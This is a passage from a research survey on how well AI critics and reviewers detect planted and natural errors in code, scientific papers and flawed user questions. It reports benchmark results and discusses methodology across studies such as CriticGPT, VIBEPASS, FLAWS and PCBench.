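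The right balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms also depends on how the comments are used. For automated checks that grade a model's code during training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer to catch as many errors as possible and accept more false alarms. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the released reviewer's comments. This rate is only a rough guide to precision, since a programmer may ignore a real bug or make an unnecessary change.

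### Planted bugs compared with natural ones

The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down for a clear problem. The version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning, without the search procedure, could write less comprehensive critiques of these answers than ChatGPT did, even though it caught more planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many error types that were rare among the planted bugs.

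Two other differences contributed. This version of CriticGPT flagged problems less readily, so it made fewer false complaints but missed more bugs. ChatGPT also had more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs. Learning from planted bugs did help with natural ones, but less than the scores on planted bugs suggested.

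The natural bugs are also an imperfect test. A person had already noticed each one, so performance on them reveals little about how well a critic finds bugs that raters overlook.

OpenAI's planted bugs were harder to find than natural ones, but the planted bugs in Mahmud's hardware designs were easier. A program inserted each of Mahmud's bugs by making one small change, such as swapping an operator. Mahmud suggests that such a change is easy to see, whereas a model's own mistake is in code written to look right. The type of bug made almost no difference to the rate of false alarms. The models rejected correct versions of the designs 22% of the time in one test and 21% in the other.

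Natural bugs also need checking. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "buggy" designs had no logical error and failed their tests only because of how the simulator handled timing. Half of the bugs the models appeared to miss were in these six designs, which Mahmud then removed.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far larger difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.847 on 100 planted bugs but only 0.066 on 50 real code changes. Most of this difference probably comes from factors other than planting. The real changes were about 20 times longer, and the researchers built the answer key automatically from the lines that each bug fix had altered, which can include reformatting and unrelated tidying. On another set of 50 real changes, with an answer key compiled by people, the same model scored 0.364.

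### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues tested whether CriticGPT's skill at finding bugs carried over to other tasks by running it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

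The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from answers it had not preselected, so these figures don't show that critiques made people four times better at finding errors. Suppose second raters without help would find serious problems in 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT flagged 250 of the 1,000, 24% of those would also be 60. Using the critic would then reveal no more errors than an ordinary second reading, although people would have to review only a quarter of the answers. If it flagged 500, the total would be 120, twice as many.

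The contractors in the first exercise also read the critique before deciding. Some may have noticed a real problem they would otherwise have missed, but others may have accepted an exaggerated complaint. A fairer test would have people review the same flagged answers with and without the critiques. Still, a critic trained on code helped turn up hundreds of apparent errors, mostly outside programming.

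### Choosing the right program

OpenAI wanted critics that would help people rate answers accurately, and tested this directly on hard programming-competition problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The 2022 team got a similarly weak result when it asked people to choose between summaries.

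McAleese and colleagues suspected that the comparison was uneven. They had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT to get a correct one, while the critic had only one attempt at each solution. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. But the result still leaves a gap in the argument for CriticGPT, because that argument assumes that people who catch more bugs will also give better ratings.

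The team also trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, then selected the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of these. The 2022 experiment had used the discriminator's performance to estimate the model's ability to recognize flaws, but here the discriminator missed bugs that a critic could describe. The comparison favors the critic, which could object to several parts of the code and get credit if one of them contained the bug. The team left the critique-discrimination gap to future work.

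### VIBEPASS: proving that a bug exists

Researchers can ask the model for a test that makes the program fail, instead of asking people to rate a bug report. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but it starts from zero and only replaces that value when it finds something larger. It works on the list 3, 7, 2, but on the list −5, −2 it returns 0 instead of −2. The second list, with the expected answer −2, is a test that proves there is a bug. It isn't a critique, because it doesn't explain what is wrong, but anyone can confirm the bug by running the program on that list.

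In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge a program, write a test of this kind, and repair the program. Other models had written the 173 faulty programs for 76 competition problems, so the bugs were natural. The programs were nearly correct, with the median program passing 71% of the official tests. A model's test counted only if its input followed the problem's rules, the faulty program gave the wrong output, and an accepted human solution gave the output the model expected.

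The table gives the average share of programs for which models succeeded at each stage and all the stages above it.

| Stage | Model told there is a bug | Model not told |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the program faulty | – | 71.4% |
| Writes a valid input | 86.4% | 68.3% |
| The input exposes the bug | 63.8% | 55.9% |
| The expected output is also right | 61.3% | 49.9% |

The hardest part of writing a test was finding an input that exposes the bug. When the presence of a bug was known, models that found such an input almost always gave the correct output for it too. The judging figures should be read with some caution because every program was faulty, so they don't measure the rate of false alarms.

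Bansal and colleagues found that success dropped steeply at two points in the chain. It fell by 14.7 percentage points between writing a valid test with the right output and finding an input that exposes the bug, and by another 21.2 points between having a test that exposes the bug and producing a working repair.

On average, models repaired fewer faulty programs when they had a test meant to expose the bug. They repaired 47.6% when they knew only that the program was faulty, 45.9% when they also got a test from an earlier attempt, and 41.6% when they had to write a test first and then use it. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* announcement attributes this to tests that fail to expose the bug and so mislead the model into changing the wrong thing.

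Bad tests can't be the whole explanation, because even good ones did not noticeably improve repairs. When Bansal and colleagues looked only at cases where both tests were good, models repaired 63.9% of programs without a test, 57.8% with a test from an earlier attempt and 64.2% with a test they had just written. The earlier test seems to have made repairs worse. Each experiment ran only once, so small differences may be noise.

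Across the 12 models, the correlation between solving the problems and writing tests that expose the bugs is about 0.80, or 0.64 without the weakest model. This suggests a closer relationship than the researchers describe, since they conclude that this kind of bug finding does not scale with general coding ability. Near the top, though, the models rank differently on the two tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems but exposed the bug in only 69% of the faulty programs when told that there was one, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 74% and exposed 80%.

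### Bugs that developers found in real projects

Competition programs are short and self-contained, unlike most software. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced the CRBugBench benchmark, built from 1,000 past code changes in 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the projects accepted the changes, and the other half were found afterwards.

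An AI agent reviewed each change with access to the rest of the code, without being told that there was a bug, and ranked its comments by severity. Three models then judged whether any comment matched the known bug. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, while Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%.

Much of this improvement came from making more comments. Claude Opus 5 made about six per review and Opus 4.6 about two. If only the top comment in each review counts, Opus 5 caught 42% of the bugs and Opus 4.6 caught 36%, a gap of 6 points instead of 24. Yang and colleagues measured only recall, so it is unknown how many of the additional comments were correct. They might describe other real bugs or be false alarms like those in CriticGPT's longer critiques.

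Asking for a more comprehensive review helped some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about five comments instead of three and caught 5.8 percentage points more bugs in its top five. Claude Opus 5 wrote about ten comments instead of six, but it caught no more bugs in its top five and only 1.4 points more in its top ten.

Across six leading models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in 56.2%. They ran code in only 8% of their turns. In one case, every model accepted a false statement about what the program did, which appeared in both the programmer's description and a code comment.

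The models' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. But this difference in visibility accounted for only a fifth of the drop in performance, and the models may also have lacked specialized knowledge about the private code.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent, Claude Opus 5, would together catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs, but they did not test such teams. Half of the bugs were, by design, ones that people had caught in time, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half, which gives 50% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%. The estimate assumes that people would review just as carefully when they could see an agent's comments, and that they would act on every correct comment despite having to sort through wrong ones too.

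## Errors planted in scientific papers: FLAWS and the 2026 reviewer audit

Running a program can prove it has a bug, but no comparable test exists for a scientific paper, and two referees may disagree about whether a passage is wrong. Researchers who test AI reviewers therefore often plant errors in papers, as McAleese and colleagues did in code. Papers are also longer than the answers in most earlier tests, and the evidence against a claim may be ten pages away from it.

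### Breaking a paper's main claims

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors that undermine what a paper sets out to show. They took 623 papers accepted by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, then did the following with each paper:

1. List the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, rewrite one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds up but the text still reads coherently.
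3. Check that the rewritten text introduces an error and doesn't just point out an existing weakness.
4. Discard the error if it looks too easy, or if a fresh copy of the same model can find it.

The last step kept only 39% of Gemini's 4,025 errors and 7% of GPT-5's 9,154. The finished benchmark has 713 altered papers with one error each.

One of the papers is about reviewers who secretly agree to review each other's work. Conferences match reviewers to papers partly by topic similarity and partly by the reviewers' own bids. Gemini changed the formula for the match score, where the bid is 1 if the reviewer asked for the paper and 0 otherwise:

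original: score = ½ × similarity × 2^bid

altered: score = ½ × similarity + 0.1 × bid

With a similarity of 0.52, a bid raises the original score from 0.26 to 0.52, but the altered score only to 0.36. The paper reports that colluders got up to 30% of the papers they wanted, which is hard to believe if a bid raises the score so little.

Five models read the altered papers as PDFs. Each could return up to ten excerpts that might contain an error, with the most serious first. A model identifies the error within k guesses if any of its first k excerpts matches a passage that the error affects. An excerpt matches if its wording is similar enough or if a judge model accepts it. Grok 4's sixth excerpt contained the altered formula, so Grok 4 gets credit at k = 6 and k = 10 but not at k = 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned four excerpts and missed the error.

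| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 | Average number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

Much of GPT-5's lead at k = 10 comes from returning more excerpts. Dividing the number of excerpts by the share of errors found gives about 22 excerpts per error for GPT-5 and 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all five models fall between 19 and 25. GPT-5's result is still somewhat impressive, because a model's later guesses should be worse than its first ones, yet GPT-5 found errors at a similar rate over a longer list. But a person with time to check only one excerpt per paper would do about as well with Grok 4.

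As with OpenAI's planted bugs, selecting errors that a model had missed probably lowered these scores. The scores measure only whether a model can locate the error. Grok 4 got credit for the collusion paper because the wording matched, although the judge model had rejected the excerpt. The planted errors seem valid, since human annotators accepted 57 of the 58 they checked. Xi and colleagues did not measure how many of the other excerpts were false alarms.

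### 357 errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms, and they varied the type and severity of the errors. They used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted online after the models' training data ended. For each paper, they prepared one clean copy and three copies with four errors each, one of each type. Across the three altered copies, each type appeared once at each of three severities. They planted 357 errors instead of 360 because one astrophysics paper had too few equations to alter.

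The examples below are from the astrophysics papers.

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A cited figure of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | A cited observation becomes a prediction from simulations | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | A count in a table changes from 47,279 to 47,269 | A 200-fold speedup cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes instead of 4 | 14 galaxies become 140 in the abstract |
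| Mathematics | A plus sign becomes a minus sign | A sum becomes a product | A standard formula gains a square root |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | An expanding phase becomes a contracting one | The abstract contradicts the results |

Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voted on whether each review had reported each error. If they were unsure or disagreed, another judge with access to the whole paper could decide. The first vote was unanimous 93.5% of the time. One researcher also judged all the reviews of one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

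The table below shows how often the reviewers found errors of each severity, averaged over all systems except two that found almost nothing.

| Type | Astrophysics: subtle, clear, blatant | Machine learning: subtle, clear, blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9%, 13%, 24% | 22%, 31%, 52% |
| Numbers | 54%, 59%, 72% | 57%, 70%, 71% |
| Mathematics | 47%, 40%, 59% | 55%, 59%, 64% |
| General | 54%, 41%, 69% | 71%, 45%, 81% |

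Blatant errors were the easiest to find in every row, but clear errors were not always easier to find than subtle ones. For general errors, this is because the subtle ones are mostly typos and broken references, which are easy to spot even though they do little harm. The clear ones include claims about evidence that appears nowhere in the paper, and a reviewer has to search the paper to notice that the evidence is missing. A good proofreader can therefore score fairly well on general errors while missing many of the ones that matter.

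### How much depends on the instructions

Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same models three prompts. The shortest was a single sentence asking for a referee report. A 471-word prompt named the four types of error and gave a brief example of each. The longest had 5,946 words and contained the operating instructions of Skepthical, an AI reviewer the team had built. The table shows the share of planted errors found, with the false-alarm rate on the clean copies in brackets.

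| Model and field | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% (9.2%) | 76.1% (21.4%) | 81.1% (13.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% (5.9%) | 65.9% (10.9%) | 72.2% (11.5%) |
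| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% (3.5%) | 48.9% (21.4%) | 51.1% (22.7%) |

On astrophysics papers, the longest prompt helped Claude and Gemini a lot and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. GPT-5.5 still had room to improve, since the 471-word prompt raised its score by eight points on the same papers, and the longest prompt raised its score by 17 points on machine learning papers.

Gemini found 2.4% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers with a one-sentence prompt and 45.2% with the longest prompt. The short prompt's rate was low mostly because Gemini had not checked for these errors. A test using only that prompt could have wrongly suggested that it cannot spot them. A detection rate is at best a lower bound on a model's ability, and nobody knows how much a better prompt would raise the rate.

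GPT-5.5 ranked first, Claude second and Gemini third with every prompt in both fields. But GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini on astrophysics was 49 points with the shortest prompt and 24 with the longest, so a claim about how much better one model is needs to mention the prompt.

The longer prompts also hint at the test by naming the four types of error that the researchers planted. Skepthical's instructions tell the reviewer to look for sweeping generalizations and for references to evidence that the paper lacks, both of which the benchmark plants. The team says it did not adjust any prompts in response to these papers or results. Still, the same people designed the instructions and the errors. The prompts may help less with natural flaws, because nobody can tell a reviewer in advance what kinds of mistakes a real author has made.

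Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found the same kind of effect in two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions. The models found 12.1% of them when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's statements against its results, tables and figures, so instructions can make up for some lack of scrutiny. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend. The models found fewer errors when given both the text and the figures than when given the text alone.

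### What tools added

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run Python and download papers in the audit. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so Zubeldia and colleagues could compare it with a single call to the same model.

Whether tools helped depended on the prompt. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without running any code. It found 28.8% of the errors, compared with 36.7% for the single call. With the longest prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the astrophysics papers and found 61.0%, compared with 53.3% for the single call. The gains were in numbers (12 points) and mathematics (16 points), where one would expect scripts to help. On machine learning, where the papers contain fewer equations, tools made no reliable difference.

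Skepthical always downloads the cited papers to check the citations. Claude Code could have done the same, but in the astrophysics runs it never did. Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 29%. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3%, less than Claude Code with the longest prompt, which found 60.0%, and GPT-5.5, which found 57.8% without opening any cited papers.

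Differences in the citation errors explain about a quarter of the models' improvement. A Claude model classified the errors for the team and judged that someone familiar with the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors without reading the source, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The rest of the improvement presumably comes from the models knowing the machine-learning literature better, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that checking adds little when it takes the same knowledge as answering. Scores on machine-learning papers, which most tests of AI reviewers use, may therefore overstate how well a model would do in other fields.

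Overall, Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found 68.9% and 76.1%, a statistically indistinguishable result. Skepthical costs about $2.41 per paper, several times as much as a single call. The extra money seems to buy fewer false alarms, which made up 2.8% of Skepthical's complaints in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, compared with 17.1% and 21.4% of GPT-5.5's.

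Combining systems may catch more errors. On astrophysics citations, the errors Skepthical and Claude Code found overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Together they would find roughly 61% of the errors (1 − 0.533 × 0.733), compared with 46.7% for Skepthical alone.

### False alarms

The audit's false-alarm rate is the share of a reviewer's complaints about the clean copies that the checks found clearly false. It can rise even when false complaints fall, if total complaints fall by a larger proportion. On machine learning, the longest prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9 and its total complaints from 131 to 69, so its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0%.

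Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among those made by the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. These figures are less certain than the detection rates. The judges of general complaints often disagreed with each other, and no person checked their verdicts. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical complaints were false, which may have favored Skepthical.

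The "clean" copies evidently had flaws too. GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints about just 15 papers, and 119 of those complaints were not clearly false. Some must be matters of opinion, but others are probably real flaws that the authors and their colleagues missed.

The penalty for false alarms can decide which model looks best. In *SciReview*, experts planted a few plausible conceptual errors in research texts from their own fields. GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. When a single false alarm disqualified a run, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. If GPT-5.4 found about as many errors in runs without false alarms as in runs with them, only about one run in six (10/62) had no false alarms. The experts also rated Gemini's reviews highest overall, but in Zubeldia's audit Gemini 3.1 Pro found the fewest errors of the three large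 models.

### Flaws that the reviewer noticed but left out

The two systems that found almost no errors in the audit were small models built for reviewing papers. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning. The 14-billion-parameter PaperAudit-Bench detector found 2.3% and 2.8%. Their size may explain these results, though another small model did much better on a different test.

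*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to keep a log of a paper's claims, open questions and notes as it reads. The model updates these entries when it finds new evidence. For example, if the introduction claims that a method works across domains but the experiments cover only one, the model should record the mismatch. Each strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

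They tested it on papers from Dycke and Gurevych's *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, which alters a paper's findings, results or conclusions so that its reasoning no longer holds. Dycke and Gurevych had asked AI reviewers for ordinary reviews and, as Xi and colleagues describe it, measured how much the reviews' focus on soundness changed once the error was added. This measure can show whether a reviewer reacts to an error, but not whether it locates the error. Fang and colleagues instead counted an error as found only if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses.

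ProReviewer found 27% of the errors in 115 papers. The best competing system, which used a model with 397 billion parameters, found 21%. Fang and colleagues also trained three other reviewers from the same 8-billion-parameter model and on the same data as ProReviewer. Two that learned only by imitating examples found 2% and 5%, and one that also used reinforcement learning found 17%. This suggests that OpenReviewer's poor result has at least as much to do with its training as with its size. Human reviews may not contain many examples of the checking these tests require.

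Fang and colleagues also used the log to examine 150 errors that ProReviewer had missed, 50 of each type. About half of the missed errors in results were numbers that it had not compared with the relevant table or figure. The hardest errors in findings were those that swapped cause and effect. The most common problem with conclusions, accounting for 44% of the misses, was that the model had recorded the inconsistency in its log but left it out of the review in favor of complaints such as missing baselines.

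ProReviewer's reviews mentioned 27% of the altered conclusions. If the log contained 44% of the remaining 73%, the model had found about 59% in total, more than twice as many as it reported. This differs from the critique-discrimination gap because the model had already put these flaws into words but misjudged their importance. A test that scores only the final review will underestimate how many flaws such a model finds.

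Publishing the whole log would recover some of these flaws but also include the model's mistakes. Two people checked 172 log entries that the reviews cited and found that 22 misreported the paper, for instance by taking a number from the wrong row of a table. Entries that no review cited may be even less reliable.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Most planted errors leave evidence. If an abstract reports 140 galaxies and the rest of the paper reports 14, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the two, without knowing any astrophysics. Alharbi deliberately kept the contradicting evidence in each paper so that the errors could be detected. But a scientist who miscounts the galaxies at the start will probably write the same wrong number everywhere. Planting an error also means changing or adding text, whereas many real flaws are omissions, such as a control experiment that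 nobody ran. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, novelty and significance because these have no clear right answer to score against.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the same AI reviewer on planted and real errors. They mapped how the claims and evidence in 257 conference papers depend on each other, and planted 1,164 contradictions at varying distances from the main claims. Their reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and wrote four reviews of each paper, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims. They then ran it on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. It raised a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal notice in 26% of cases, and exactly the same problem in 16%.

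This drop is hard to interpret because most of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics and physics, while the planted contradictions were in AI papers. The withdrawal notices are also a poor reference for grading. One described the error only as a flaw in Lemma 9. The AI review flagged the proofs of Lemmas 7 and 9, and the judge model did not score this as an exact match.

The planted contradictions may also have been easier to spot because some didn't fit with the sentences around them. When people read 50 of them, they thought 34% didn't fit, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Teo and colleagues therefore expect planted contradictions to be easier to find than genuine mistakes.

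Designers can make planted errors about as hard to find as they like. Both Teo's test and FLAWS target a paper's main claims, yet the best model in FLAWS found only 39% of the errors with ten guesses. The two tests use different models and scoring, but their errors also differ. For FLAWS, Xi and colleagues asked for changes that stay consistent across the paper and discarded errors that the model inserting them could find. A score on planted errors therefore partly reflects how hard the designers tried to hide them, and a journal can't use it to estimate what share of the mistakes in its submissions an AI reviewer would catch.

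## Flaws in the question that nobody asked the model to check

In the tests described so far, the critic was told to look for flaws, even if only through a request to review a paper. Chatbot users rarely ask for this, and when their question rests on a mistake, they usually don't know it.

In one math problem, a skein of yarn holds 364 yards and Mariah uses a quarter of a skein, but the amount she used is also given as 182 yards. A quarter of 364 is 91, so the problem contradicts itself. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went over this conflict several times in its working, then settled on 182 yards and gave its final answer without mentioning the contradiction. Pointing it out would have been an unasked critique, because the user only wanted the answer and had not told R1 to check for errors, which would have made it a critique on request.

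A benchmark that tells models to find the error can't measure unasked critique, because the models then know that there may be an error and that their task is to report it. Without that instruction, a model has to decide for itself to check, and then decide that the flaw is worth mentioning. Current models can be very good at critique on request. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, checked medical physics calculations. They caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors, most of which were large, and wrongly rejected at most 4% of the correct calculations. These results don't show whether the same models would object if someone asked them to use a wrong calculation.

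### The same flaw with and without an instruction to check

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured both kinds of critique with a benchmark called PCBench. They used 1,200 math problems at three levels: school problems, Chinese college entrance problems and hard competition problems. GPT-4.1 planted flaws of four types:

- A new statement contradicts a given one. For example, a school has both twice and three times as many boys as girls.
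- A new statement contradicts what follows from several given ones, as in the yarn problem.
- The user supplies the start of a solution, which contains a wrong step, and asks the model to finish it.
- The user supplies a whole solution with an error in it and asks about a different step.

Each model received the sound problem, the flawed problem, and the flawed problem with an instruction to check the premises and report any errors. Another model judged whether the response pointed out the flaw. Fixing the flaw without mentioning it did not count. In one case, the user's partial solution gave 20% of $75 as $30. DeepSeek-V3 used the correct figure of $15 and reached the right total, but it failed the test because it never mentioned the error.

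| Model | Flaws raised unasked | Flaws raised on request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 35.3% | 70.1% |
| Average of all 15 models | 25.6% | 66.3% |

Removing the instruction lowered the average score by 41 percentage points and changed the ranking almost completely. o4-mini was second best when asked for a critique and worst when not asked. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.10, so a test of critique on request would have been nearly useless for predicting which of these models point out flaws unasked.

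The eight reasoning models pointed out somewhat more flaws than the other models when asked to check for them (69% compared with 64%), but about the same share when not asked (26% compared with 25%). The effect of reasoning on the unasked rate differed between model families. Switching reasoning on increased that rate by 6 to 11 points in all three Qwen3 models, while their rate on request stayed about the same or fell slightly. But R1 pointed out half as many flaws unasked as DeepSeek-V3 did. So reasoning doesn't by itself make a model less likely to point out flaws, and the difference may come from what developers reward in training. Li and colleagues suggest that training favors completing the user's task over questioning it.

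With reasoning off, increasing Qwen3's size from 8 to 235 billion parameters raised the rate at which it caught flaws in the question by 10 points when it was asked to check for them, but by only 4 points when it wasn't.

Models pointed out flaws without being asked less often when the problems were harder. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from about 48% on school problems to 29% on competition problems. Direct contradictions were the easiest flaws to detect, and wrong steps in partial solutions were the hardest. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern in four small models answering factual questions. The models detected contradictions more easily than plausible falsehoods, even when the prompt warned them that the question might contain errors.

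PCBench never gives the instruction with sound problems, so it can't measure how many false alarms the instruction causes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), telling a model to look for missing premises raised false alarms on sound reasoning from 20% to 50%, while raising detection of omissions by 11 points, to 90%.

### Model family, size and readiness to object

A largely overlapping team extended the test to questions with images, again without asking models to check for flaws. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed inputs. One input paired a request to identify a structure at the base of the skull with a geometric diagram, and GPT-5.2 confidently named a structure anyway. On average, models pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of cases.

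The researchers attribute differences between models mainly to family, meaning the training methods a developer's models share, and less to size. Overall scores, which combine detection with response quality, differed by less than 10 points within a family but by more than 30 between some families. The three Qwen3-VL models led, with detection rates of 53–60%. The sizes of the Claude, Gemini and GPT models aren't public, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of family and size.

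The Qwen models also objected to far more sound inputs. Li and colleagues tested seven models on 639 pairs of flawed and sound inputs. The last column below is the difference between a model's objection rates on the two kinds of input, which is zero for a model that objects at random.

| Model | Flawed inputs criticized | Sound inputs criticized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% | 40.0 |
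| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7% | 20.3% | 35.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.3% | 2.0% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6% | 21.8% | 30.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2% | 0.9% | 24.3 |

By this measure, the largest Qwen model's lead over Claude shrinks from 19 points to 2, and the smallest Qwen model falls below Claude and both Gemini models. Size now matters about as much as family, since the Qwen models differ by 9 points. Much of the difference between families seems to come from how readily models object rather than how well they tell flawed inputs from sound ones.

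The false alarms would matter a lot in ordinary use, where most questions are presumably sound. If one question in 20 were flawed and these rates held, 57% of Claude's objections would be correct, compared with 14% of the largest Qwen model's.

Arena, which publishes model rankings, reports similar effects of model size and family on BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, clearly rejected only 13% of the questions, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, clearly rejected 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with 91%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several families it made results worse.

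### Scores that count only the flaws a model raised

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests models as shopping and reading assistants. The model receives a user's history, a list of items and a request with a flawed premise. In one case, the user asks for a book with type larger than 12 points, but the data doesn't include font sizes.

Nine of the eleven models pointed out the flaw in 54–60% of the 4,623 requests. The other two, Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, did so in 19% and 23%. Size alone can't explain the gap, because Qwen3.5-35B, a newer model with reasoning, scored 56.5% with half as many parameters as the larger Llama model. False alarms were rare this time. On 400 pairs of requests, the models objected to 49% of the flawed versions and 0.55% of the sound ones.

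Once they had raised a flaw, the nine better models usually identified its cause. Judges scored this from 0 to 2, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. The nine models scored between 0.88 and 0.92. This is a conditional score, since it leaves out every flaw that the model failed to raise. An overall score counts those as zero:

overall location score = detection rate × location score given detection

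For GPT-5.5, this is 0.596 × 0.917 = 0.55. The conditional score measures the quality of the critiques GPT-5.5 offers. The overall score is closer to what a user with a flawed request can expect.

Models can rank differently on how often they raise flaws and how well they diagnose the flaws they raise. In MMPCBench, GPT-5.1 raised 32% of the flaws and scored 0.90 for diagnosing those, while Qwen3-VL-235B raised 60% and scored 0.74. GPT-5.1's overall diagnosis score is therefore 0.28, and Qwen's is 0.44.

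A conditional score can be lower for a model that raises more flaws, even if it also explains more of them correctly. Suppose two models are tested on 100 flaws, and both raise the same 40 obvious ones and correctly explain the same 38. The second model also raises 30 subtle flaws and correctly explains 18 of them. Its conditional score is 56/70 = 80%, compared with 38/40 = 95% for the first model, although its overall score is higher, at 56% compared with 38%.

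High conditional scores are also less impressive in unasked tests than they would be in a test of verdicts, where a critic can be right without identifying the flaw. A model that objects to a request for a book recommendation will normally specify the problem, so raising the flaw is nearly the same as locating it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that detection is the main bottleneck, and the arithmetic supports this. If GPT-5.5 perfectly located every flaw it raised, its overall score would rise from 0.55 to 0.60. If it instead raised every flaw and located them as accurately as it does now, its score would rise to 0.92, though it would probably locate the flaws it currently misses less accurately.

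### Failing to see a flaw or failing to mention it

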